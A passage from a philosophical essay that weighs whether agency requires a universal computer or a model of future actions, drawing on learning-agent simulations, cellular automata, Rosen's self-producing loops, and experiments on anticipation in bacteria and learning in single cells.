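After one success with the left arrow, and ignoring forgetting, the two weights for that arrow are 2 and 1, so p for the correct move is 2/3. The robot also remembers whether each connection led to success the last time it was used. If it thinks of a move without a good record, it can go back to the arrow and think again before moving. With up to R attempts, its chance of choosing correctly is

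1 − (1 − p)^R,

which is 67% for one attempt, 89% for two and 96% for three. In simulations with 1,000 robots of each kind, those that could think twice learned faster than those that acted on their first thought.

Forgetting also limits how much memory the robot needs. A weight that gains 1 at every step and loses a fraction γ of its excess over 1 never rises above 1 + 1/γ, which is 51 for the value γ = 1/50 that Briegel and De las Cuevas used in the comparison. Rounding the weights to a few decimal places would turn the whole robot into a finite automaton with random transitions.

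This robot hardly plans, however, because it compares an imagined move with a remembered reward without working out what the move would lead to. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does predict where its actions lead. The agent has a fixed number of belief states, each of which predicts one observation, and it learns which belief state follows each action. It needs no outside reward for this, because correct predictions strengthen the connections that produced them. To plan, it calculates the expected free energy of its actions and prefers those that bring it closer to a chosen observation. The third creature of Corcoran and colleagues uses the same kind of quantity.

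Pazem and colleagues tested the agent on a task that required well-timed responses and on a grid where the agent could see only part of its situation. They report that it learned to tell apart situations that looked the same, and that it found the best policy for any target observation. This is a much better counterexample to premise 3 than the circuit in the room, because the agent learns its own model and can take on new goals. They simulated it on ordinary computers, but a fixed circuit could do the same arithmetic to any chosen precision. *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses a generalised form of the approach to interpret quantum learning machines.

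An agent of Briegel's design can still imagine only those new episodes that its rules for recombining memories allow. Briegel and De las Cuevas contrast this with a universal simulator, which can calculate how any system of a certain kind will behave once someone supplies the laws. Their agent has to rely on fragments of its own experience. Those may be enough for finding food or guarding a door, but the agent could fail against an opponent whose behaviour is unlike anything it has met.

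### Predicting other agents

Bach requires universality because the world contains such opponents, whose behaviour depends on changing internal states. In his conversation on Clearer Thinking, he contrasts predicting them with recognising a bird. A bird can appear at many angles and positions, but a system that passes information in one direction, from image to answer, can still pick out the correlations among the pixels. As an intelligence test, Bach suggests asking children who have never programmed to write programs, because the usual pattern puzzles don't measure the ability to design machines with changing internal states.

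For example, a rival might give way at a feeding place three times in a row, attack the fourth time, and then repeat the pattern, looking the same every time. An animal that relies on appearance can learn only that the rival attacks in a quarter of their meetings, but one that models the rival as a machine with four internal states can predict every attack.

The number of possible rivals grows rapidly with the number of internal states. If a rival can receive two signals, perform two actions and be in any of k internal states, its rule table has 2k entries. Each entry specifies one of k next states and one of two actions, so there are (2k)^(2k) possible tables. That is about 17 million for four states and about 10^26 for ten. No animal could have a separate circuit for each ten-state table, but each table can be written in 100 bits, and a single mechanism that reads tables could run any of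 them.

Tables become impractical for rivals with longer memories. A rival that remembers whether it won or lost each of its last 20 fights has more than a million internal states, but a short instruction such as "attack if you won more than half of them" might describe it completely. An animal that can use descriptions like this for any rival it might meet needs some working memory and a general way of following instructions, so it has to be programmable. This is a good argument, and it gets stronger as the rivals become cleverer.

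But working out what an agent wants is often enough to predict it, and takes less computation than simulating it in full. A gazelle doesn't need to simulate a cheetah's brain if it can expect the cheetah to turn towards it. Dennett's intentional stance is useful for this reason. Full simulation also fails when two agents try it on each other, since each simulation would have to contain the other. At least one of them has to use a simplified model, however much computing power it has.

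Bach's argument is also somewhat circular. He says modelling agents takes Turing machines because agents are typically Turing complete, but premise 3 is supposed to help establish that agents are Turing complete. If many agents are more like the circuit in the room, modelling them takes much less than a Turing machine. And an animal alone on an island would still be an agent, even if it had nobody to predict.

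The argument therefore supports the claim that a system must be programmable if it has to predict whatever agents it may meet, including kinds that neither evolution nor a designer prepared it for. This fits Bach's cautious 2017 claim that systems with enough general computing power tend to do better if they develop models. The argument doesn't rule out agents that lack such power.

### Universality without agency

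If programmability isn't necessary for agency, it might still be a useful sign of it, provided that non-agents in nature don't have it. But some very simple systems are programmable, at least in theory. One is Rule 110, an elementary cellular automaton of the kind the physicist Stephen Wolfram began studying in the 1980s. It has a row of cells, each black or white, and a rule for producing the next row. A cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. Otherwise it becomes white.

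Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal. As the rule is applied repeatedly, certain patterns of cells move along the row and change when they collide. Cook found a way to arrange these patterns so that some carry data and others process it, which lets the row perform any computation. Nothing in Rule 110 has a preference or acts on anything, so universality is not sufficient for agency.

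In 2021 the mathematicians Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of an ideal fluid that can imitate a universal Turing machine. A particle's starting position encodes the program and its data, and the particle later enters a particular region if and only if the program stops. No algorithm can decide for every starting position whether the particle will reach that region.

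In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram generalized from examples such as Rule 110 and proposed the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. If he is right, a turbulent stream can compute anything that a brain can. Bach's fourth premise would then be false, and universality could not distinguish cells from storms.

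The theorems don't establish anything so strong. Cook's computer works only if someone carefully arranges the starting row, including patterns that repeat endlessly on both sides. The fluid in the 2021 construction has no friction and flows through a curved space chosen for the purpose. The construction stores data in ever finer digits of the particle's position, so a slight disturbance would erase most of the data. Real streams have friction and are constantly disturbed, and nobody has shown that a natural stream can run a program.

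Bach can defend his boundary between cells and storms by saying that a universal computer in the relevant sense must keep its program intact, read it reliably and accept a new one, which rules out streams. This makes sense, but the boundary then depends largely on these extra conditions. Even if the chemistry of cells is universal, as Antikythera claims, it matters more for agency whether a cell uses its chemistry to model what its actions would lead to.

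### Autonomy and undecidability

Azadi argues in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) that if a system is autonomous, some questions about its behaviour are undecidable. The paper's first theorem treats the agent as the head and rule table of a Turing machine and the environment as its tape. An agent that can pursue arbitrary goals could carry out any computation by writing on its surroundings and reading the results. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop, so no algorithm could answer every question about what such an agent will do.

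Treating the environment as a tape is a good idea. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can do calculations that would never fit in their head, which suggests that universality can belong to an agent together with its surroundings. But the conclusion depends on the phrase "arbitrary goals". Those goals include imitating any Turing machine, so an agent that can achieve all of them is universal by assumption. The statement of Azadi's second theorem omits this condition, so it also covers agents with only a few fixed goals, and there is no reason to expect their behaviour to be undecidable.

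The circuit and the room together have fewer than 400 million possible states, so they must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same sequence. A computer can simulate them until that happens and so find out everything the circuit will ever do. The same is true in principle of any closed system with finitely many states and fixed rules, however large it is. Azadi acknowledges that the theory often assumes unlimited resources.

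There is also a problem with Azadi's definition of computational irreducibility, Wolfram's term for processes that nobody can predict faster than by running them. Azadi bases the definition on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a certain output from a certain input. A process P counts as irreducible if, for almost all inputs i, the complexity K(P(i)|i) approaches the resources needed to run P on i. But P can itself be written as a program that turns i into P(i), so the shortest such program is at most a constant longer than P's own description, however long P runs. If "resources" means running time, no process whose running time keeps growing with its input could meet the definition. Azadi would need a measure that accounts for how long the shortest program runs.

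These objections don't rule out a weaker claim about unpredictability. Predicting a good chess program's next move may take about as much calculation as the program does, so an observer with a slower computer can't predict it in time. But the same observer can't predict how a pair of dice will land, and dice don't make choices, so being unpredictable to an observer isn't enough to make a system an agent.

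## Whether living cells compute, and whether their agency is computation

According to premise 4, only cells and what cells make have universal computation in nature. The results about streams and cellular automata cast doubt on "only". It is also unclear whether cells are universal in the sense the argument needs, which is being able to store and run a description of whatever has to be modelled. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They think the agency of living things isn't computation at all, which would make a cell's computing power irrelevant.

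### A machine that builds itself

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. If the machine followed a full description of itself stored inside it, that description would have to include a description of the description, and so on.

Von Neumann avoided this by using a single description in two ways. Machine A reads a tape and builds whatever the tape describes. Machine B copies a tape without interpreting it. Machine C runs A, then runs B, and puts the new tape into the new machine. If φ(X) is a tape that describes X, then

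A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

produces a second copy of all four items. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because B copies it. The design also allows for heredity. If the tape describes an extra part D, a copying error in D's description will affect every later generation, while damage to D itself will affect only one machine.

*Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025) is an interview with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher behind the Antikythera chapter. He points out that von Neumann had this idea before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In cells, he says, machine A is the ribosome, which assembles proteins from instructions, and machine B is DNA polymerase, which copies DNA. He also claims that von Neumann proved machine A to be a Turing machine, and that anything that replicates must therefore be a computer.

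Von Neumann proved that a machine built around a stored description can copy itself. He made his design universal because he wanted it to build anything a tape could describe. He didn't prove that simpler designs can't copy themselves, and at least one can. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton published a pattern of 86 cells in a cellular automaton, shaped like a loop with a short arm. The arm grows, bends round into a second loop and separates after 151 steps. Langton's loop uses its description twice, as von Neumann's machine does, but it can't run programs and builds only loops.

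The Antikythera chapter makes the more careful claim that open-ended evolution needs such a constructor. This is more plausible, because a machine that can build only loops will soon run out of new things to build. But building and computing are different abilities, since a machine that could build anything could build a computer without being one, just as a factory can.

Agüera y Arcas also reports an experiment in which self-copying programs arose from random noise. The result suggests that self-copying arises easily where computation is available, but it can't show that self-copying requires computation, because the medium could already run programs.

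### Reading and writing DNA

Bach's picture of the cell is closer to Turing's machine than to von Neumann's, with DNA as the tape and a head that reads and writes it. The ribosome is a poor match for that head. It reads an RNA copy of a gene three letters at a time, adding the amino acid specified for those letters in a table of 64 entries, until it reaches a stop signal. It moves in one direction and never writes on the tape, so on its own it is a finite automaton that produces an output.

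The whole cell does more than this, because some of the proteins that ribosomes make attach to the DNA and change which genes the cell reads next. Cells sometimes also write to their DNA. In the system known as CRISPR, many bacteria copy a piece of an invading virus's DNA, around 30 letters long, into their own and later use it to recognise the same virus. The copy is a record of experience, but the bacterium can record only this kind of experience.

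*Oxytricha*, a single-celled pond organism, comes closer to general rewriting. It keeps some of its genes in dozens of scrambled pieces, and after mating it cuts and splices them into working order. In 1999 Laura Landweber and Lila Kari proved that a formal model of this process could carry out any computation, though as far as anyone knows, *Oxytricha* uses the process only to unscramble its genes.

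Cells can also run new programs. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised a bacterial genome of just over a million letters and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell's descendants had the features of the species that the new genome described. A cell therefore has a mechanism that reads a stored description and carries it out, which is most of what programmability means. However, the description is a program for making proteins, and to model anything, the cell would have to compute with those proteins.

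### Computing with molecules

The biologist Dennis Bray argued in 1995 that the main job of many proteins is to process information. The activity of a protein that responds to a signal molecule often follows the formula

activity = sⁿ / (Kⁿ + sⁿ),

where s is the concentration of the signal, K is the concentration that produces half of the maximum activity, and n measures how sharp the response is. If n = 1, raising the activity from 10% to 90% takes 81 times as much signal. If n = 4, it takes only three times as much, so the protein works almost like a switch. Cells combine such switches into simple logic. For example, *E. coli* makes its enzymes for digesting lactose in quantity only if lactose is present and glucose is not.

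*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that what a device computes depends on a threshold that an interpreter chooses. Suppose a gene yields 0, 50 or 100 protein molecules a minute when none, one or both of two signals are present. An observer who counts anything above 40 as "on" will see a device that detects either signal, while an observer who sets the threshold at 80 will see one that requires both. This is a fair point about a gene in isolation, but in a cell, other things respond to the protein. If the next gene switches on only above 80, it will do so only when both signals are present, whatever threshold the observer prefers.

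Logic of this kind gives a cell fixed circuits, which aren't programmable. In 2008 David Soloveichik, Matthew Cook, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck studied whether a well-stirred solution with a finite list of reactions could run any program. Their design stores each number as the count of one type of molecule, and reactions add or use up one molecule at a time. A machine that can add one, subtract one and do something different when a count reaches zero can run any program, as long as the counts can grow without limit.

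The difficult step is detecting that no M is left, because a molecule can't react with something that isn't there. The molecule that represents the machine's current state reacts with any M it meets, and if it meets none for long enough, a slow "clock" reaction changes it instead. Suppose one M is left, and the state molecule would react with it once a second on average, while the clock reaction happens once every 1,000 seconds on average. The chance that the clock reaction happens first, and the machine wrongly registers zero, is then 1 in 1,001.

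Over a long computation even rare errors would add up, so the clock has to slow down as the computation goes on. If the error chance of the nth test were 1/(100n²), the chance of even one error would stay below 1.7% no matter how many tests there were. Soloveichik and his co-authors proved that such chemistry can run any program with an arbitrarily small chance of error, but is not universal if that chance has to be zero.

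Storing b bits as a count of molecules can take up to 2^b molecules. An *E. coli* cell has roughly three million protein molecules, so a single count that used all of them would hold about 21 bits, less than the 24 bits that the planner with the delayed heater needed. Cells can store bits with far fewer molecules in genes that stay on or off, and two dozen of those would be enough for that planner. A cell therefore has room for a small planner, though this doesn't mean that any cell contains one.

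Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, cite chemical solutions that compute without any living components, though they soon run down. Chemists prepared these solutions, so they count as made by cells and don't contradict premise 4.

### Computing without looking ahead

Soloveichik's theorem is about what chemical reactions could compute if someone chose them for that purpose. Sand has the same kind of potential, because engineers can turn it into computer chips. But Bach's argument requires that cells actually use computation to model what their actions would lead to.

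The Antikythera chapter describes something close to this. A bacterium detects sugar one molecule at a time, as each docks with a receptor, so it has to estimate the concentration from the number of recent dockings. If the dockings are independent, an estimate from N of them has a typical error of about 1/√N, or 10% for 100 dockings and 1% for 10,000. Counting for longer makes the estimate more precise but also more out of date, because the bacterium is swimming. The chapter calls the result a predictive model because the recent docking rate is also a good guess at the rate over the next few moments.

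This forecast doesn't include any actions, so the bacterium can't use it to compare continuing to swim with tumbling. The theorems about chemistry and self-copying don't imply that cells do more than this. Experiments on cells' behaviour are needed to find out whether some do.

### The argument from relevance

Jaeger and colleagues begin their argument with the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because its rules specify the squares, the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where useful clues are scarce and ambiguous and the features that might matter are unlimited.

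1. An algorithm can work only on a problem that is already well defined, with a starting point, a goal and a set of possible steps.
2. An organism's surroundings don't come divided up in this way.
3. The organism therefore has to pick out what is relevant before any algorithm can start.
4. No algorithm can do all of this picking out.
5. All organisms, from bacteria to people, do it.

It follows that something essential to how organisms act is not an algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues call this process relevance realization.

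They give several reasons for thinking that algorithms can't pick out what is relevant. One is that relevant things share no property that an algorithm could test for. Another is that nobody can list everything that might be relevant. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue the same for the uses of an object, which they say can't be treated algorithmically because no list of them could be complete. One of Kauffman's favourite examples is the screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or spear a fish.

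The most important reason is that an algorithm searching for the relevant features of a situation faces a regress. It needs a defined set of candidates to search through, but choosing that set is another problem of relevance, which would need its own search, and so on. According to Jaeger and colleagues, rules of thumb don't help, because a creature has to know what kind of situation it is in before it can pick the right rule.

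Jaeger and colleagues begin their own explanation with goals, since nothing is relevant to a system that has none. They trace an organism's first goal to self-production, as other supporters of the organisational account do. From then on, the organism's goals, the actions it can take and the opportunities around it keep changing one another. A patch of sugar is an opportunity only for a cell that needs it and can reach it, and eating the sugar changes both the cell's needs and its surroundings. They conclude that only organisms are true agents, and *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) applies this conclusion to machines.

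### How a bacterium knows what matters

The argument from incomplete lists is weak because a finite rule can cover cases that nobody has listed. A pocket calculator can add two numbers that no one has added before. Similarly, a program that could reason about shape, weight and friction could work out that a screwdriver will hold a door open, even if nobody had told it about door wedges. Roli and colleagues could answer that somebody chose those three properties, and that some other use will depend on one the programmer left out, such as smell. But organisms also fail to detect some properties. *E. coli* navigates with only five kinds of receptor and can't steer by anything that doesn't affect them.

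The regress is a better argument, but it needs an explanation of how organisms escape it. Jaeger and colleagues give one for bacteria, which they say can tell good from bad because of trial and error over countless generations of ancestors. This stops the regress because bacteria with useless receptors left fewer descendants, and nobody had to define a set of candidates first.

The explanation also weakens their conclusion. If a bacterium realizes relevance by sorting things in a way it inherited from blind trial and error, then a machine that got its way of sorting by the same process should realize relevance too. If such sorting doesn't count, bacteria don't realize relevance, and the claim that all organisms do is false. Similarly, an animal can learn within its lifetime which sights and smells predict food by trying things, provided that evolution has given it senses and hunger to start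 from. A learning machine also needs a starting point, and it isn't obvious why one provided by an engineer should be different in kind.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe a relevant experiment, although they use it to make another point. Researchers used an evolutionary search to change the sizes and connections of transistors on a chip that steered a robot by sight. The search found circuits that relied on faint electrical effects that were peculiar to that chip and that nobody had listed as relevant. These circuits did noticeably worse even when the researchers moved them to another part of the same chip.

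Jaeger could fairly reply that the search succeeded because it ran on a real chip. Simplified and algorithmic versions of the evolved circuits failed to reproduce their behaviour. The researchers also chose the robot's task. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that only organisms can exploit what nobody listed in advance, but not against the claims that physical contact with the world matters and that the robot's goal wasn't its own.

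Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines*, raise a similar regress against the theory that living things evaluate their surroundings by what they mean for survival. An organism can evaluate something only through some change inside itself. If the organism has to evaluate that change as well, the regress begins again. If it doesn't, a blind mechanism has done the evaluating, and a machine could contain one too. On this view, the regress is a problem for any theory in which every judgement requires an earlier one, whether the theory is about organisms or machines.

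These objections don't affect the claim about goals, which doesn't depend on the limits of algorithms. Jaeger seems to accept something like this. On Brain Inspired, he agreed that people might one day build a device with judgement of its own, though he thinks this is a very long way off and would require hardware that maintains and manufactures itself. If such hardware would be enough, then his account depends mainly on self-production.

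### Rosen's closed loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had already tried to prove that self-production can't be fully simulated. He used Aristotle's idea of an efficient cause, the maker of a thing, such as the sculptor of a statue. A factory machine makes goods but was itself made in a different factory, whereas a cell makes the enzymes that make its products. Rosen called such a system closed to efficient causation, because it takes in food and energy from outside but produces all of its efficient causes itself.

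He described the loop with three functions:

f(a) = b, Φ(b) = f, β(f) = Φ.

The enzymes f turn food a into products b. Enzymes wear out, so a repair system Φ makes new ones out of the products. Φ wears out too, so β makes a new one. To avoid needing another maker for β, Rosen let the products b play that part. In *Life Itself* (1991) he argued that no computable model can fully capture a system with such a loop, because each part depends on the others for its existence. Jaeger and colleagues accept the argument as rigorous, and compare it to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

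A small example shows that the loop itself is easy to compute. Each part of the system is a whole number from 1 to 6, and one part acts on another by multiplying the two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7. The food is 3, the enzyme is 2, the repair system is 5 and the product is 6.

| Maker | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme, 2 | Food, 3 | 2 × 3 = 6, the product |
| Repair system, 5 | Product, 6 | 5 × 6 = 30, remainder 2, the enzyme |
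| Product, 6 | Enzyme, 2 | 6 × 2 = 12, remainder 5, the repair system |

Each of the three makers comes from another, and only the food comes from outside the system. A program could also test what happens when parts go missing, if each maker works only on the material in its own row. If the product and the repair system disappear, the enzyme can make the product from food, and the product can then restore the repair system. If the enzyme and the product disappear, the repair system has nothing to work on, so the loop cannot restart.

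Researchers have also challenged Rosen's argument in more serious ways. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that his central proof is invalid, though Aloisius Louie, Rosen's former student, defended it. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed the closed loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can describe exactly what Turing machines can compute. In 2010 Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues simulated a small chemical network that was closed in Rosen's sense. The network either sustained itself or collapsed, depending on how it started.

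Jaeger and colleagues also mention what the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls the starting problem, which is that none of the makers in such a loop can begin work until the others are there. A simulation avoids this by starting with all of them present. Real cells do too, because each inherits working parts from the cell that divided to form it. How the first cell started is a hard question about the origin of life, but it doesn't show that the loop can't be computed.

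Rosen's supporters can object that the number 5 doesn't really make the number 2. A person or a computer does the multiplying, so the efficient cause is still outside the system. They are right, but in making this objection they give up the claim that nobody can compute the loop, and claim only that a system can compute the loop without having it.

### Simulating a cell and being one

Whether a simulated agent would be an agent depends on whether agency is more like adding, which a simulated pocket calculator really does, or like getting things wet, which a simulated storm doesn't do.

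Self-production is like the storm, because a simulated cell makes no proteins, and the computer running it lasts just as long whether the simulated cell thrives or dies. But planning is like the calculator, because a laptop simulating the circuit that planned for the delayed heater really does compare the eight plans, and could use the result to control a real heater. So people who disagree about whether a simulated agent is an agent may agree about everything a computer can do, and disagree only about whether agency is planning or self-production.

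It is also a mistake to conclude that cells must be computers because computers can simulate them. Jaeger and colleagues call this the equivalence fallacy, and point out that Turing's theory was originally a model of people doing calculations by rote. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands make the same distinction with Watt's governor, which computes nothing although an engineer can model it on a computer. Even a perfect simulation of a cell wouldn't show that the cell is a universal computer in Bach's sense.

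On Brain Inspired, Jaeger argued that any model of a living system will be incomplete because the system can always do something the modeller didn't include. This is probably true, but it is also true of storms. It also doesn't follow that the missing part is impossible to compute, since the modeller may not have thought of it.

### Room for a decision

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take the possibility that living things do something non-computable more seriously than these replies do. They accept that computation can describe most of what organisms do, because staying alive requires mechanisms that work consistently. But they argue that if every step follows from the one before by a computable rule, an agent cannot decide anything. They suggest that organisms may have come to exploit some non-computable physical process. Its influence would have to be very small, because a large disruption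 would destroy the order that keeps the organism alive. They call this a conjecture and acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated undecidability in nature, as opposed to mathematics.

Their argument is really about determinism, because a system that followed a non-computable law would be no freer to depart from it than one that followed a computable law. A random event, such as radioactive decay, would break the chain of causes, but it wouldn't be a decision. On Bach's account, no break is necessary, because an agent decides by comparing futures and acting on the result, which a deterministic circuit can do.

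*Closing the Loop* (2024) agrees with Jaeger and colleagues that algorithms can't fully capture how organisms find what is relevant, but criticises them for equating computation with Turing machines and conventional computer designs. It describes self-production and anticipation as "hypercomputational", meaning beyond what any Turing machine can do. Nobody has built a hypercomputer or identified one in nature. If cells were hypercomputers, premise 3 would also need rewriting, because a universal computer might not be enough for the kind of agency cells have.

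### What each side would have to show

To defend premise 4 for single cells, Bach would need evidence that a cell can store new descriptions during its lifetime, run them with some general mechanism, and use the results to choose what to do. Biologists could look for this by exposing cells to rules their ancestors never met, such as sugar being safe after two flashes of light but poisonous after three. A population that adapted over many generations would show only that evolution had found a new reflex. A single cell that learned many unrelated rules, and applied them correctly to new combinations the first time, would be much better evidence. Without such evidence, cells are universal only in the sense that someone could build a universal computer out of their parts. Single cells would then not be agents by Bach's strict criterion, though animals with brains still might be.

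Jaeger and his co-authors would need to find something that an organism does and that no program could do equally well with the same senses, body and history, or a process in cells that no calculation can approximate, even allowing for the random motion of molecules. This would be difficult, because they say their account is compatible with the known laws of physics, and nobody has found a physical process that a computer could not, in principle, approximate. They could instead drop the claim about algorithms and keep the one about self-production. Even if a computer could calculate everything a cell does, living agency would still differ from planning, and the cell would have something at stake that a chess program lacks.

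## Which living things look ahead

Red squirrels bury nuts in autumn and dig them up in winter, but they can bury nuts without planning ahead. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels on liquid food in bare cages, where they never saw a nut or any soil. When he gave them their first nuts, they scraped at the hard floor, pushed the nuts down with their snouts and made the movements of covering them with earth. These squirrels knew nothing about winter. They behaved this way because, over many generations, squirrels that buried nuts had been more likely to survive and breed.

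Natural selection can therefore fit an animal's behaviour to a future that the animal has no information about. Premise 2 is stricter because it requires the individual to contain a model of what its actions would lead to. To show that an organism has such a model, an experimenter has to rule out inherited behaviour and simple learning as explanations.

### Telling planning from habit and instinct

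A planner can choose well in a new situation because it can work out what each option would lead to. But the squirrels also handled their first nuts correctly, so a test for planning needs a situation that the organism's ancestors never faced either. A newly built maze meets this condition better than a nut.

Another test is to change what an action is worth without letting the animal perform it. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away, fed some of the rats pellets and made them ill with an injection. When the lever came back, those rats pressed it less. It no longer delivered anything, so they couldn't have learned from pressing it that pellets were now bad. A Q-learning program would have pressed as before, because its score for pressing changes only when it presses. Adams later found that enough practice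 turned pressing into a habit, so that rats kept pressing after the illness if they had already earned 500 pellets, but not if they had earned only 100.

Sensitivity to a changed outcome still doesn't prove that an animal compares futures. It could store a forecast of where it usually ends up, which computer scientists call a successor representation. If M(s, s′) is how often the animal expects to visit place s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is what it gets there, then the value of starting from s is

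V(s) = Σ_s′ M(s, s′) R(s′).

When food at one place goes bad, its R falls and every V that depends on it falls too, without the animal imagining any journeys. Blocking the animal's usual path with a wall is a harder test than spoiling a reward, because M records the journeys the animal used to make and stays wrong until the animal has learned the new routes.

In animals with brains, researchers can also look for neural activity that goes through the options one by one before the animal chooses. Such activity shows that the brain represents the options. To show that the choice depends on this activity, researchers have to disrupt it and see whether the animal chooses worse.

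### Bacteria that get ready early

*E. coli* steers towards food by comparing its concentration over about the last second with its concentration over the few seconds before. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly mixed a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, into a solution with a higher but uniform concentration of an attractive chemical. For a while the bacteria swam smoothly, as they do when climbing a gradient, although there was no gradient. Their memory holds information about the past few seconds, but not about where a turn would take them.

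The way *E. coli* responds to two sugars is a better candidate for foresight. In the gut it meets lactose first and maltose about three hours later, according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that lactose also switches on the genes for digesting maltose. National Geographic's *Microcosm Week* reports that bacteria grew faster on maltose if they had met lactose first, but not if they had met other sugars. The effect ran in only one direction, since maltose neither switched on much of the machinery for lactose nor sped up growth on it. The order of the sugars in the gut explains this pattern, which a general response to sugar would not.

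Suppose maltose follows lactose with probability p, being ready for it is worth b, and making the proteins early costs c. Early production pays if

pb > c.

This can matter without any bacterium estimating p. Mitchell and colleagues grew *E. coli* on lactose without maltose, which made p zero, and after 500 generations the bacteria no longer prepared for maltose. If making useless proteins slowed growth by 1% per generation, the bacteria that made them would decline relative to those that didn't by a factor of about 150 over 500 generations, since 0.99^500 is about 0.0066.

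In the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead*, Yitzhak Pilpel, one of the researchers, compares this loss with Pavlov's dogs, which stopped salivating at a bell once food no longer followed it. He says that in microorganisms "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning". Unlike the dogs, individual bacteria lack the ability to unlearn the connection. Their population lost it because some bacteria outgrew others.

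*E. coli* also uses heat to prepare for the gut. A bacterium that enters a mammal's mouth warms up before it runs out of oxygen, and heat alone switches on genes for living without oxygen. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes how researchers separated the two responses by repeatedly exposing bacteria to heat with plenty of oxygen for many generations. Yeast's response to stress follows the same one-way pattern as *E. coli*'s response to sugars. The stresses of early fermentation make yeast resistant to later ones, but the later stresses don't make it resistant to the earlier ones.

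Later work complicates the case for anticipation in *E. coli*. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) grew the bacterium on six sugars and a fatty acid, energy sources that are unevenly spread along the gut. Its gene activity matched what anticipation would predict in 67% of cases. The match rose to 83% for sources whose amounts rise and fall together along the gut, where a cell has much less to anticipate.

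Galactose was an especially clear mismatch. It is plentiful before maltose, so if the bacteria were anticipating maltose, galactose should switch the maltose genes on, but it switches them off. Rai and colleagues created random mutations, screened 455 colonies and found some in which galactose did switch the genes on. Mutation can therefore produce the anticipatory response, but these mutants were 12% to 20% less fit than ordinary bacteria, even when maltose arrived an hour after the galactose.

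All of this is consistent with natural selection and doesn't require any single cell to model actions it doesn't take. Like the heating timer, an *E. coli* that meets lactose prepares in advance without comparing alternatives.

### Cells that change their response

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to pond debris and sweeps food into its mouth. In 1906 the biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he kept squirting it with an irritating powder, it first bent away, then reversed the beating of its cilia (tiny hairs), then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. In 1967 two researchers failed to reproduce this sequence, and biologists stopped believing it. But the two had used a related species, *S. coeruleus*, because they couldn't get *S. roeseli*. *S. coeruleus* much prefers to swim, and it left as soon as they disturbed it.

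Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with the right species. Jennings's powder rarely worked for them, so they released pulses of plastic beads in a preservative solution near the cell and filmed its response. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first, and 30 of the 44 had also bent or changed the beating of their cilia. Where a cell did both, it bent or changed its ciliary beating before it contracted in 40 of 44 cases. Few cells went through the whole sequence in order, but the order of the behaviors was far from random.

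Dexter and colleagues describe the cell as changing its mind. It does need some memory, because it responds differently to similar pulses, but the memory can be very simple. After each contraction, the cell either lets go or stays attached, and the proportion still attached after k contractions fell roughly as

e^(−0.689k), or about (1/2)^k.

This is what would happen if each cell tossed a fair coin after every contraction and ignored earlier contractions. A finite automaton with a few internal states and a source of randomness could produce the whole pattern. The order of the responses also makes sense without any forecast by the cell. Letting go means giving up a feeding site, so cells that first tried responses that let them stay would tend to leave more descendants.

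Single cells can also learn. *S. coeruleus* habituates, gradually ceasing to contract when someone taps its dish repeatedly. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein synthesis speed up this habituation, the opposite of their effect in animals. Whether single cells can learn to connect two events is more controversial. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, revisited the neglected work of Beatrice Gelber, who reported in the 1950s that *Paramecium* learned to gather at a wire that had carried food. According to Refractor, Gershman and his collaborators have since found that *S. coeruleus* can learn such associations, in work that had not yet been peer reviewed. If the result holds up, a cell can learn within its lifetime that one event tends to follow another.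 That would be an advance on the inherited responses of *E. coli*, but it wouldn't show that the cell compares courses of action, since even an animal can connect a bell with food without doing so.

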